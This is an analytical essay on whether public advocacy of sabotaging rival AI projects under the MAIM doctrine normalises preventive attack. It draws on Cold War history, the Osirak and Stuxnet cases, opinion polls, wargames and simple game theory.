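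On 25 August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews openly advocated preventive war in a speech at the Boston naval shipyard. *What Are We Waiting For?*, a documentary history of the controversy, quotes him as saying that Americans should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". He reminded his audience that the patriots of the American Revolution had started a war for freedom, and asked Americans to become "aggressors for peace". A few days later General Orvil Anderson, who headed the Air War College, told a reporter that he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week" if ordered to.

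The administration reacted quickly. The Air Force suspended Anderson, and President Truman contradicted Matthews in a radio broadcast on 1 September. Truman said that Americans did not believe in preventive war, which he called "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States" (Truman Library, 1950). Matthews kept his job for almost another year and then became ambassador to Ireland.

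In the short run, open advocacy strengthened the rule against preventive war. NSC-68, a secret document, had already rejected such a war, and Matthews's speech gave Truman a reason to reject it publicly. An editorial in The Charlotte News praised Truman for doing so, on the grounds that the speech had risked misleading people abroad about American policy.

Time's *Background For War* (1950) observed that preventive war "stays on the tongues of the American people" even though Truman had muffled official discussion. The argument for it, according to the magazine, was that American superiority in atomic weapons would never be greater. The arguments against were that the Soviets had probably already hidden between 10 and 60 bombs, and that the Red Army would overrun Western Europe while the two countries exchanged atomic blows. Matthews received admiring letters, and one man sent him the words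 of a marching song.

This looks a bit like what critics of MAIM fear, since a news magazine was considering as strategy what the president had just called a weapon of dictators. But there is no sign that public support for it grew. Silverstone reports that in July 1950, before the speech, 15% of Americans told Gallup that the United States should declare war on Russia. In August 1954, 13% agreed with going to war while the country still had the advantage in atomic and hydrogen bombs, and 76% disagreed. The questions differ and the polls are four years apart, so they could miss a temporary rise in support, though not a sizeable, lasting one.

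A president's public rejection of preventive war may reveal little about what he has considered in private. In 1953, his first year in office, Truman's successor Dwight Eisenhower told his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that an endless arms race might force Americans to consider whether their "duty to future generations" required them to start a war at the best moment. On 24 June 1954 he asked the National Security Council whether the United States should now get ready to fight the Soviet Union, adding that he had never raised the question facetiously. Seven weeks later a reporter asked him about calls for preventive war from "people in high places". Eisenhower (1954), in *The President's News Conference*, called such a war "an impossibility today" and said he "wouldn't even listen to anyone seriously" who talked about it. When another reporter asked whether his objections were only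 military, he said there were moral and political ones too, but the idea was too unthinkable to need them.

By the end of 1954 he had signed a policy paper rejecting preventive war. Silverstone thinks his reasons were practical: Soviet retaliation would have killed millions of Americans, nobody knew what to do with the world afterwards, and Congress could hardly debate a surprise attack in secret. Marc Trachtenberg, whose archival research Silverstone draws on, has admitted that the documents proved him wrong about how common preventive motives were. In a review of Trachtenberg's essays (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012, *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*), Robert Jervis summarises Trachtenberg's view that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger in the Cold War than many scholars realised, and adds that two of the reviewers find him a bit too enthusiastic about it. Even on a more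 cautious reading, the public taboo limited what presidents said much more than what they considered.

It's hard to credit the taboo against preventive war with stopping a US attack on the Soviet Union. In July 1947 the United States had 13 atomic bombs. A year later, during the Berlin blockade, it had 50 bombs and 32 aircraft to deliver them. The defence secretary and the Air Force chief of staff wanted Truman to consider a war plan that needed about a hundred bombs, and its planners expected to kill up to seven million Soviet citizens. Silverstone concludes that the early Cold War is not a fair test of whether a democracy can start a preventive war, because people had so many other reasons to oppose this one.

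Defenders of MAIM can therefore take only limited comfort from the episode. Ruining a training run, at the bottom of the escalation ladder, kills nobody, so revulsion and fear of reprisal would restrain a government much less than they restrained Truman and Eisenhower. The comparison is better for missile strikes on data centres in China, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### What Soviet propagandists did with it

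Soviet officials complained about American war talk well before Matthews gave his speech. In September 1947, Andrei Vyshinsky, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly that the press, mainly in the United States, was running a "furious campaign" in favour of a new war, according to a record held by the National Library of New Zealand. That November the Assembly passed a resolution condemning war propaganda in any country.

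American officials knew that belligerent speeches gave the Soviet Union material to use against the United States. In 1949 Congressman Cannon gave a speech about the forces he wanted to see aimed at the Soviet Union. In a memorandum, Secretary of State Acheson called the speech "perfect ammunition for Mr. Gromyko", the Soviet delegate at the UN. Truman's adviser Clark Clifford considered it one of the most dangerous speeches he had seen.

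Soviet broadcasters also made use of a speaker who held no office. CIA's *Weekly Survey* (1950), a digest of Soviet broadcasts from the fortnight after Matthews's speech, describes a commentary about Carl Spaatz, a retired Air Force general then working for *Newsweek*. The commentary presented him as a "gallant ancient warrior", bored with his peacetime job, who wanted to use the atomic bomb in Korea and turn the fighting there into a world war. Schmidt is at least as prominent as Spaatz was, so foreign broadcasters might well use his words in the same way.

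Moscow could quote a threat for propaganda without believing it. *USSR Survey* (1951), written by American monitors, noted that Moscow kept describing the Korean War as the first phase of an attack on the Soviet Union and China, but judged that the tone and amount of the publicity "do not seem to betray any real Soviet concern". It also reported that the Soviet army and navy newspapers had printed versions implying that American action was imminent, which Moscow did not broadcast to the public. It interpreted these versions as a stimulus for the military elite, who would write any Soviet doctrine of striking first.

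In 1955 Soviet military writers began to argue for a surprise strike on an enemy who was about to attack, while insisting that this was not preventive war. The memory of the German invasion of 1941 and the arrival of hydrogen bombs explain this change at least as well as anything Americans had said in 1950.

### Two Israeli strikes on reactors

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Silverstone classes this as a preventive strike because Israel feared what Iraq might do with a bomb years later. The Israeli government had not publicly campaigned for a general right to carry out such strikes before the raid. Two days after it, Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against it, a principle that commentators soon called the Begin doctrine.

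On 19 June the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously passed Resolution 487. It strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter, told Israel to refrain from any such acts or threats in future, and said Iraq was entitled to redress. It imposed no sanctions. The Reagan administration delayed delivery of some fighter aircraft to Israel until later that summer.

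The condemnation faded with time, at least in Washington. After the Gulf War of 1991, Dick Cheney, then secretary of defence, gave the Israeli commander who had planned the raid a photograph of the wrecked reactor, with a note thanking him for making the American campaign easier. Cheney was vice-president when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. His gift shows that a senior official treated a condemned attack as a success, though it doesn't show that the Osirak raid caused the invasion.

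On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in eastern Syria that international inspectors later judged very likely to have been a reactor. This time Israel did not claim a right to attack or announce a doctrine, and it did not officially admit the attack until 2018. Syria complained to the UN about an intrusion into its airspace, but it denied that the building was a reactor and cleared the site. The Security Council took no action, and almost no government except North Korea's protested.

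Israel's attack on a reactor in 2007 drew far less criticism than its first such attack in 1981. The norm against these attacks may have weakened, as Annan's argument about precedents would predict. But the silence of both governments in 2007 could also explain the difference, because Israel did not claim the attack and Syria did not complain that a reactor had been hit, which left other governments with little to respond to. Several of Syria's neighbours were probably also glad that the building was destroyed. A state that announces its attack and its reasons forces other governments to take a position, and in 1981 they opposed the attack. If the same holds for AI, a public doctrine of sabotage would give other governments an early chance to defend the rule against preventive attack, which secret sabotage would not.

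### A doctrine from the White House

In 2002 President George W. Bush himself advocated preventive force. In June he told graduates at West Point that "if we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long". His National Security Strategy, published in September, acknowledged that lawyers had usually required an imminent threat to justify preemption, but said the United States must "adapt the concept of imminent threat". It used the word "preemption" throughout. Richard Betts, in the roundtable on Trachtenberg's essays, calls the administration's blurring of preemptive and preventive war "a major corruption of strategic debate".

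Six months later the United States invaded Iraq. Silverstone, writing a month before the invasion, thought the Iraq problem had clearly inspired the new strategy, so the doctrine was partly a cause of the wish for war and partly a result of it. He also thought that no democracy had ever debated and approved a preventive war so openly. About 77% of senators and 69% of representatives voted to authorise the war. Most supporters cited the danger that Iraq might help terrorists use weapons of mass destruction, which they admitted was hard to prove, while most members who voted against the war objected that no threat was imminent.

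Officials in other countries were soon making similar claims:

- **Russia.** On 11 September 2002 Vladimir Putin threatened to strike Chechen fighters sheltering in Georgia and invoked the right of self-defence.
- **Australia.** On 1 December the prime minister, John Howard, said he would be prepared to act against terrorists in a neighbouring country who were planning to attack Australians. Several governments in South-East Asia protested.
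- **India.** In April 2003 the foreign minister, Yashwant Sinha, said that India had a better case for preemptive action against Pakistan than the Americans had had in Iraq.

The timing makes it hard to treat all three statements as imitation. Putin spoke after Bush's speech at West Point but nine days before the strategy appeared, and Russia had been fighting in Chechnya for years. Howard spoke seven weeks after bombers in Bali had killed 88 Australians. Only Sinha explicitly compared his country's position with that of the United States, and he cited the invasion of Iraq rather than the strategy document. The Bush administration rejected the comparison. India did not attack Pakistan, and Howard did not send forces into a neighbouring country on this ground. Governments made the claim much more readily than they acted on it, probably because each still had to live with its neighbours, one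 of which had nuclear weapons.

This is also the relevant period for the claim that preventive self-defence is a "cascading norm". As its title suggests, *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, a 2014 article by Kerstin Fisk and Jennifer Ramos on the war on terror and the use of drones, gives more weight to what states do than to what they announce. Washington killed suspected militants abroad year after year and publicly defended the practice, which gave other governments a great deal to copy. Even if such a norm has spread, it concerns attacks on small armed groups. A government that accepts drone strikes on militants may still regard an attack on another major power's industry as an act of war.

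The lasting change is easier to see in the United States. *Preventive War and American Democracy* (Silverstone, 2007) says that for decades after 1945, American politicians and citizens believed it was wrong to start a war without a real and present threat. An essay on the history site Bunk (2017) argues that this belief had disappeared from mainstream foreign policy within about twenty years. In the debate over North Korea's weapons, politicians objected to the likely consequences of an attack, but hardly anyone called the idea itself abhorrent. An article in Military Strategy Magazine makes a similar observation about Hillary Clinton, who promised as a presidential candidate to use force if Iran pursued a nuclear weapon. Journalists reported the promise widely but almost nobody debated it, although Matthews had caused a scandal with much the same idea in 1950.

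This is one of the clearest cases of normalization in this history. It came after official doctrine, a war and years of drone strikes, which all stemmed from the attacks of September 2001, so nobody can say how much the doctrine contributed by itself. But people had publicly called for preventive force since 1945, and those calls alone had not normalized it.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the opposite case, because the sabotage came without any public argument for it. Security researchers discovered the malware in 2010, after it had damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, probably about a thousand of them. Journalists later traced it to a joint American and Israeli programme that began under George W. Bush and continued under Barack Obama. Neither government officially admitted responsibility, and neither had argued beforehand that states were entitled to wreck one another's industrial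 equipment.

Nobody had publicly advocated Stuxnet, so advocacy can't have caused what followed, but others still learned from the attack. In August 2012 malware that American officials attributed to Iran wiped the data from some 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Around the same time Iranian hackers repeatedly knocked the websites of American banks offline. An American intelligence memorandum from 2013, which later leaked, suggested that Iran had learned from the cyberattacks on its own systems. Stuxnet was not the only cause, because Iran had other reasons to attack, including new sanctions on its oil and banks.

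The Iranians copied Stuxnet's method without needing a justification from it. Advocates of sabotaging AI projects later did use Stuxnet as a justification, citing it as a model or a precedent. Keeping sabotage secret therefore only postpones its effect on the norm. Once the operation is exposed, advocates can cite it, and the government responsible has never had to explain what limits it thought it was observing.

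### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, military commanders and nuclear scientists. It called the attack preemptive, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran could produce a nuclear weapon within a year, or perhaps within months. American intelligence officials had said in March that Iran was not building one. On 22 June American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites, including the underground enrichment plant at Fordow, and the United States told the Security Council that it acted in collective self-defence.

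Governments responded very differently than they had in 1981. Three days after Israel attacked, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, affirmed its right to defend itself. Russia, China and many Arab and Muslim governments condemned the strikes. The Security Council passed no resolution against them, but that is weak evidence of world opinion, because the United States was one of the attackers and could veto any resolution. Western governments' positions are better evidence of a change. Britain and France voted to condemn the raid on Osirak in 1981, but both endorsed the G7 statement in 2025.

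Iran and the West went through forty-four years of hostility between the 1981 vote and the G7 statement, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had found Iran in breach of its obligations the day before Israel attacked. Some governments may therefore have been siding against Iran rather than endorsing preventive force in general. Even so, a government considering a preventive strike could reasonably conclude that it would face less criticism from friendly governments than Begin did.

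The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, on a far larger scale. The Center for International Policy's essay on the campaign treats it as a sign that legal limits on force are collapsing. In March Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

Those strikes are the closest example so far of the attacks that advocates and critics of MAIM have debated, but the resemblance is mostly superficial. Iran was already under attack, so its strikes were neither preventive nor preemptive. Amazon's data centres rent computing power to many kinds of customers, and destroying a few of them in the Gulf would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. Even without a theory of AI deterrence, a country at war with the United States has ordinary reasons to hit a large American company's property in nearby states that host American forces. Nothing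 about the timing or the choice of targets suggests that Iran's commanders were acting on such a theory.

The strikes may still affect the AI debate. Data centres had been wartime targets before; Microsoft reported in 2022 that an early Russian cruise missile attack had targeted a Ukrainian government data centre. But Amazon is one of the large American companies that build AI, so the strikes in the Gulf gave military planners a closer example to study and gave such companies a reason to think about air defence. A government had already bombed data centres when Jacob Stokes, in his 2026 report for the Center for a New American Security, urged the American government to consider the feasibility of strikes on Chinese ones.

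### Whose example governments follow

Foreign officials who have justified their own actions by citing someone else's preventive force have cited governments. Sinha cited the invasion of Iraq. When Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he invoked Article 51 of the UN Charter and listed Iraq among the wars that the West had fought without legal grounds. It would be odd for a foreign minister to cite Burnham or Russell, because a private writer has not used force that other states could claim an equal right to use. Foreign governments have mostly used private talk as propaganda, as Moscow did with Spaatz's remarks.

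Even the influence of governments is easy to exaggerate. Some strategists doubt that precedents matter much, arguing that states hardly need foreign examples to defend themselves with force. Putin would presumably have found another argument if the United States had never invaded Iraq. On this view, a precedent mainly makes it more awkward for the country that set it to object when others use force, which is a real harm but a smaller one than Annan feared.

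Private advocacy has a better record of influencing the advocates' own government, and the best example is Iraq. In January 1998 a small Washington think tank, the Project for the New American Century, published a letter urging Bill Clinton to remove Saddam Hussein from power before he could threaten the region with weapons of mass destruction. Clinton did not invade, but two of the eighteen signatories, Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, were running the Pentagon by 2001. The letter may have changed very little, since the signatories would have taken the same beliefs into office without it. Still, although they signed it as private citizens, it was a fairly good guide to what some of them would support once they had power and a crisis to respond to.

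Burnham and Russell never held that kind of office, and the officials who agreed with them in 1950 worked for a president who disagreed. The same advocacy can therefore have no effect or help to start a war, depending on who is in power when a crisis comes. For MAIM, Schmidt's access to officials probably matters more than how many people read the paper. A speech by an American president adopting the doctrine would give foreign governments more to imitate than all the essays written so far.

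## Whether advocacy changes what officials and voters will accept

Critics of public talk about sabotage often say that it moves the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without looking extreme. Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the mid-1990s to answer prospective donors who asked why they should fund an organisation that can't pass laws instead of giving to political campaigns. According to the Mackinac Center, he answered that politicians can't pass whatever they like either. They pick from a narrow set of ideas that the public will tolerate, which he called "the window of political possibilities", and a think tank can try to change what the public will tolerate.

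In the Center's example, hardly any American politician wants the government to stay out of education entirely or to force every child into a federal school, but many support vouchers or charter schools, which lie in between. The window can move a long way. Alcohol was once illegal throughout the United States, and today almost nobody in politics would ban it again. A brave politician can move the window by endorsing something outside it, but the Center considers this rare and concludes that politicians are "more followers than they are leaders".

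People now often use "the Overton window" to mean that someone can shift what is politically acceptable by loudly demanding something outrageous. Overton had in mind slow persuasion across a whole society. His theory also began as a fundraising argument, so it needs some independent support. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo provided some in 2020 with experiments on members of the Israeli parliament, who were more willing to use military force when told that the public favoured it.

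The theory fits open attacks much better than covert sabotage. A president who bombs a data centre in China, or announces a doctrine of doing so, has to defend the decision to voters. But voters can't punish a covert operation they never hear about. Public opinion therefore restrains a government least at the lowest levels of escalation, where the government is also most likely to act.

### What voters already accept

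Tomz and Weeks ran the best-known experiment on public support for preventive strikes in 2010, with 762 British and 1,273 American adults. Participants read about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months, and said whether their own country should attack its nuclear sites. The researchers randomly varied whether the country was a democracy, among other things. In Britain, 34% supported attacking a non-democracy and 21% a democracy, compared with 53% and 42% in the United States. Perceived threat and moral objections explained much of the gap between democracies and non-democracies, while the attack's expected downsides and chance of success explained little.

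About half of Americans would support a preventive strike on a dictatorship's weapons programme, years before anyone proposed MAIM. That is far more than the 13% who favoured war with the Soviet Union in 1954, though bombing a few sites in a weaker country is a much smaller undertaking. Since many voters already seemed open to preventive force, it is hard to believe that a few essays about AI would be what makes it acceptable to them.

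The result only partly applies to AI. China isn't a democracy, which should raise support for attacking it, but it already has nuclear weapons and could retaliate. Voters know what a nuclear bomb does, but they would have to take the danger of a half-finished AI system on trust. Because perceived threat mattered so much in the experiment, support for an attack would probably depend on whether people believed the warnings.

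There seems to be no national poll on attacking foreign AI projects. The nearest ones concern weapons and regulation. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 48% of Americans in a 2025 Gallup survey opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinion changed when respondents were told that another country was believed to be building them. Gallup also found that 87% thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States. The change in opinion about weapons shows how strongly a rival's behaviour can affect people's views, but wanting to match a rival's weapons is very different from wanting to destroy them.

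Other polling suggests that many voters don't care enough about winning the AI race to want drastic measures. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in April 2026 most American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the country might lose its lead. A defender of MAIM could answer that people who want AI to slow down at home may also want it to slow down in China, and the poll doesn't rule that out.

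An experiment described on LessWrong, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, asked participants whether they would authorise an immediate strike. They had first read that China's AI had begun rapidly improving itself, that China would put it in charge of its military within days or weeks, and that their advisers unanimously recommended the strike. This scenario leaves out most of what would make the decision hard, such as doubtful intelligence and disagreement among advisers. Even a large majority in favour would reveal little about support for attacking a project whose progress was uncertain.

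### Respected speakers

Schmidt's name on the MAIM paper may have made sabotage seem like a respectable subject. Political scientists call this kind of influence an elite cue, where people who know little about an issue adopt the opinion of someone they trust. James Golby, Peter Feaver and Kyle Dropp ran a survey experiment with about 5,500 Americans to test whether such cues affect support for military force. Support for using force abroad rose by about 3 percentage points when participants learned that senior military leaders favoured it, and fell by about 7 points when they learned that those leaders opposed it.

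A former technology executive probably has less influence than a general on a question of war, and most voters have never heard of MAIM. If Schmidt's endorsement matters, it matters to officials and defence analysts. The experiment didn't test these groups, who know more and hold firmer opinions than the average voter.

Open debate could leave the policy less popular than before, contrary to what critics of such debate fear. Public advocacy provokes public opposition, and opposition from respected people may influence opinion more than their support does. Something like this happened in 1950, when Matthews's speech led Truman to denounce preventive war on the radio. MAIM's prominence has also drawn criticism from experts. Erica Lonergan, who studies cyber conflict, cites it as an example of the "great deal of hype" about AI and deterrence in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial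 Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025).

### Whether talk of bombing makes hacking look restrained

An extreme proposal can also make a milder one seem more acceptable by comparison. Someone who has just read about airstrikes on data centres may feel relieved to hear that a government only wants to corrupt some files. MAIM's escalation ladder makes this comparison easy because it lists cyberattacks and missile strikes together and presents the strikes as probably unnecessary. Hendrycks told the Daily Caller News Foundation, an American conservative news service, that he wanted the ability to "do cyber attacks on data centers as a deterrent". According to the article, the goal was not to encourage physical strikes.

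Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg studied the same effect in social movements, in two experiments published in 2022 with 2,772 participants. Participants read about a moderate group and a more radical one in the animal rights or climate movement. The moderate group gained support when the radical group used tactics such as violence or destroying property. Participants identified more with the moderates and saw them as less radical by contrast, although the researchers had changed nothing about them. A radical group with extreme aims but ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

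That last result makes the study tricky to apply to AI. When Yudkowsky called for airstrikes, he made an extreme demand by an ordinary method, a magazine article. Read literally, the experiments predict that his article did little to increase support for anyone more moderate. But an airstrike is also a violent method, and readers might compare the methods a government could use in the way that participants compared activists' methods. The study doesn't show whether people would compare demands or methods. It also measured support for activist groups, whereas a cyberattack and an airstrike would both be options for the same government.

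Inspections, limits on chip exports or a treaty may seem mild compared with hacking, just as hacking may seem mild compared with bombing. Talk of sabotage could therefore increase support for a treaty instead of sabotage, and many of MAIM's critics would welcome that. It could also make every proposal to restrain AI less acceptable by associating it with war.

The contrast would probably matter most for open cyberattacks, which are in the middle of the ladder. Espionage doesn't depend on the public finding it moderate, and missile strikes are the extreme that the other options are compared with. A president would have to explain an open cyberattack on a laboratory, and could easily defend it as milder than bombing.

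### Repetition

People can also get used to an idea just by hearing about it often. Raunak Pillai, Lisa Fazio and Daniel Effron tested this in 2023 by texting 607 American adults headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, the participants judged the acts they had read about repeatedly as less unethical than acts that were new to them. More repetition generally made them more lenient.

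This is about as close as any experiment has come to the normalization that critics of MAIM describe, although the headlines reported misdeeds and didn't argue for them. A proposal to attack another country comes with reasons, and people who hear them many times may start to notice their flaws. A defence analyst in Washington is much more likely than a voter to have read about MAIM repeatedly, so any effect of repetition should appear among specialists first.

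Critics also make the idea of attacking data centres more familiar, so advocates are not solely to blame for this. Every essay that explains why MAIM would fail also describes data centres as targets, and much of what specialists have read about MAIM is criticism. If repetition alone made attack more acceptable, objecting to MAIM in print would be nearly as harmful as defending it. That seems implausible, because a critic reminds readers that there is something to object to.

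### Whether planners need the suggestion

Hendrycks and his co-authors could defend themselves more simply by arguing that military planners would think of sabotage without them. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis had doubted that states would have the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a rival's AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies "do not need much excuse" to spy on AI projects, and that cyber command doesn't need much to develop attacks on data centres, since preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is their job even when little is at stake. They add that many American national security analysts already understand the strategic argument, and that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert.

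Militaries very likely prepare for sabotage whether or not anyone publicly advocates it. Stuxnet went ahead without a public campaign, and Corn and Jensen's legal analysis of corrupting China's training data predates the MAIM paper. But a military may prepare for many operations that no president would approve. The concern is mostly that advocacy makes approval more likely, and a cyber command's willingness to plan an attack is weak evidence that political leaders would accept it.

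RAND's Infinite Potential crisis exercises offer some evidence about how people choose when they have to advise a president. In late 2025 Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 sessions built on nine scenarios about artificial general intelligence. RAND ran one scenario, Cyber Surprise, six times, and by the end the players reportedly wanted to acquire the rival's system, disrupt it and build a better one. If officials arrive at sabotage by themselves within an afternoon, the MAIM paper can't have added much to their willingness to accept it.

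The design of the exercises weakens that inference. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual format. Ten to sixteen players spend two hours as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. They do no preparation, so nobody assigns them the MAIM paper beforehand. But they discuss "courses of action presented by their staffs", so the organisers supply at least some of the options, and a player who chooses disruption may have picked it from a list rather than thought of it unprompted.

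Some players may also have known about MAIM already, and could easily have brought the idea with them, whatever the organisers put on the list. Smith and colleagues ran their own scenario, about rogue AI agents, four times from spring 2025, just after the paper came out. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and similar organisations, and most of the rest were current or former government officials. RAND had published its critique of MAIM in March 2025.

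Players' beliefs about the technology seem to have mattered more than any doctrine. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of another scenario, Two Moonshots. American intelligence reports that China is spending $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence within a year, and then an American company says it has already reached it. Players often wanted to help American companies with investment and looser energy rules. Those who thought the first country to succeed would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China.

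A formal analysis by Burdette and Demelash, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, suggests the same conclusion. The newsletter Import AI quotes its finding that an attack is most likely if leaders expect the technology to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect that the first country to develop it will keep its lead.

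*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, may therefore make an attack more likely by persuading leaders that superintelligence would be decisive, even if nobody accepts its argument that sabotage is justified. Many people who have never recommended sabotage are also responsible for that belief, including the heads of AI companies who tell governments and investors that a short lead could become permanent. Objecting only to open talk of sabotage would not address this belief, which matters more.

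A familiar piece of game theory can also yield something like MAIM. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) treats the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better by cooperating. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for both countries to sabotage each other. However, sabotage was on the list of options, as it was for the RAND players, and Root published more than a year after Hendrycks and colleagues had made it a standard option.

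### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The people who publicly discuss attacks on AI projects have become more conventional. In 2023 the most prominent was Yudkowsky, whom many readers regarded as an eccentric. By 2025 Schmidt was discussing them too, and by 2026 RAND was publishing models of mutual sabotage and the Center for a New American Security had published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report that discusses strikes on Chinese data centres. Sabotage is now a normal topic among Washington's specialists, probably in large part because of the MAIM paper, which much of the later work responds to.

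People can write about sabotage without accepting it. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster whichever course AI takes, and say that their strategy is not about restricting anyone's progress. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents and hazards, describes the call for strikes on data centres as "widely criticized as reckless". An AI system wrote that description, so it is weak evidence of how people reacted, but it hardly suggests that bombing has become respectable.

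Official policy has moved a little in a related area. On 6 March 2026 the White House published a cyber strategy that promises to use AI agents for "network defense and disruption". Kraprayoon and Ee (2026), in *When AI runs the operations*, see this as a shift towards using autonomous agents for attack as well as defence. The strategy concerns attacks carried out with AI, not attacks on other countries' AI projects. A more obvious cause than MAIM is Anthropic's report in November 2025 that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state were using its model for espionage.

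Faster progress in AI would have made officials more nervous, and given them a reason to consider drastic measures, even if neither Hendrycks nor anyone else had written about sabotage. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. That summer Congressman Michael McCaul spoke of the destruction it could do in the wrong hands and said that China was three to five months behind, which he didn't think was very long (Defense One, 2026).

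The Iran war is another likely cause. Joseph Lehman, president of the Mackinac Center, argues in The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window* that crises can very quickly change which policies the public will accept, citing the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments closed businesses and restricted travel. After the American strikes on Iran and Iran's bombing of data centres in the Gulf, a proposal to attack a data centre would have sounded less strange, whoever made it.

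The MAIM paper came out three months before the first strikes on Iran, so the war can't explain it. Many specialists then adopted MAIM's particular vocabulary, which progress in AI can't explain. In the years since, the possible causes have overlapped too much to separate by date. Better evidence would be an official who defended sabotaging AI projects in MAIM's terms, or a poll that asked the same question about such sabotage before and after a widely reported speech.

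## Whether rival capitals answer with a doctrine of their own

If the United States may disable a Chinese AI project because it could one day give Beijing decisive power, then China may disable an American project for the same reason. Critics consider this mirror doctrine, in which a rival adopts the same justification for force, a drawback of publicly advocating sabotage. Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can hardly object to it, because their scheme depends on mutual threats, and a threat of sabotage from Washington alone would restrain only Beijing.

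The two camps therefore disagree mostly about what would happen if both governments held the doctrine. Each might give up trying for dominance, or each might decide that the other was about to attack. Game theorists have studied the second outcome since the 1950s, and their models show fairly clearly when alarming talk makes it more likely.

### Precautions that frighten the neighbours

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz described a trap that can catch two states even if neither wants a war, and called it the security dilemma. A state that feels unsafe arms itself. Its neighbour can't tell what the weapons are for, so it arms too, and both end up less safe. Britain and Germany did this with battleships before the First World War, each taking the other for the aggressor. Robert Jervis later argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and preparations for one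 look like preparations for the other.

AI sabotage meets both conditions if data centres are as easy to disable and as hard to protect as MAIM assumes. Breaking into a rival's network only to learn how far its AI has got also requires much of the access that a saboteur would need, so a rival that discovers the intrusion has to guess the motive.

The American and Chinese governments already describe their own preparations as responses to each other's, as the theory predicts. In March 2026 a journalist asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about reported American interest in AI-powered tools for finding flaws to exploit in a conflict. Someone familiar with the Pentagon's thinking had called this "a response to what's coming out of China". The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that the United States had been attacking Chinese infrastructure, and preparing positions for further attacks,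 "even before the development of AI". She said China would protect itself "with all measures necessary".

Fear of a sudden attack is worse, because there may be no time to find out who is right. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) imagined a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would rather let him, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks so. Schelling wanted to know whether such fears could multiply between two people who reason correctly. He found this hard to model. The model worked best when he gave each side an unreliable warning system, so that if one side became quicker to react to alarms, the other had reason to become quicker too.

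The advantage of striking first is less obvious for rival AI projects than for the householder and the burglar, who both gain a great deal by shooting first. A state whose training run has just been sabotaged still has its missiles and hackers, and can sabotage the attacker's project a month later. Each side's fear that the other will strike first should therefore be weaker than it was between two fleets of bombers that could destroy each other on the ground. That fear would grow if AI systems became the main tools of cyberattack and cyberdefence, because wrecking a rival's data centres would then also weaken its ability to retaliate.

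### The same talk in two different games

Suppose two states must each decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to commit sabotage. Let *q* be the probability a state assigns to the other committing sabotage. The effect of raising *q* depends on how the state ranks the four possible outcomes. The table gives two rankings, with higher numbers for outcomes the state prefers. Game theorists call the first game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if neither runs off after a hare. The second is Chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

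| Outcome for the state | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 3 | 3 |
| It sabotages, the rival refrains | 2 | 4 |
| It refrains, the rival sabotages | 0 | 1 |
| Both sabotage | 1 | 0 |

In the stag hunt, a state that refrains from sabotage gets 3 if its rival also refrains and nothing otherwise. If the state thinks its rival will commit sabotage with probability *q*, refraining is worth 3(1 − *q*) on average. Sabotage is worth 2(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 2 − *q*, so refraining is better only if *q* is below one half. At *q* = 0.4, refraining is worth 1.8 and sabotage 1.6. If a run of belligerent essays then convinces the state that its rival has become more dangerous, and *q* rises to 0.6, refraining is worth 1.2 and sabotage 1.4.

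Neither side's AI has changed, and both states still prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but one of them has good reason to attack. If its rival can follow this reasoning, it will expect the attack, and sabotage will become the rival's best choice too.

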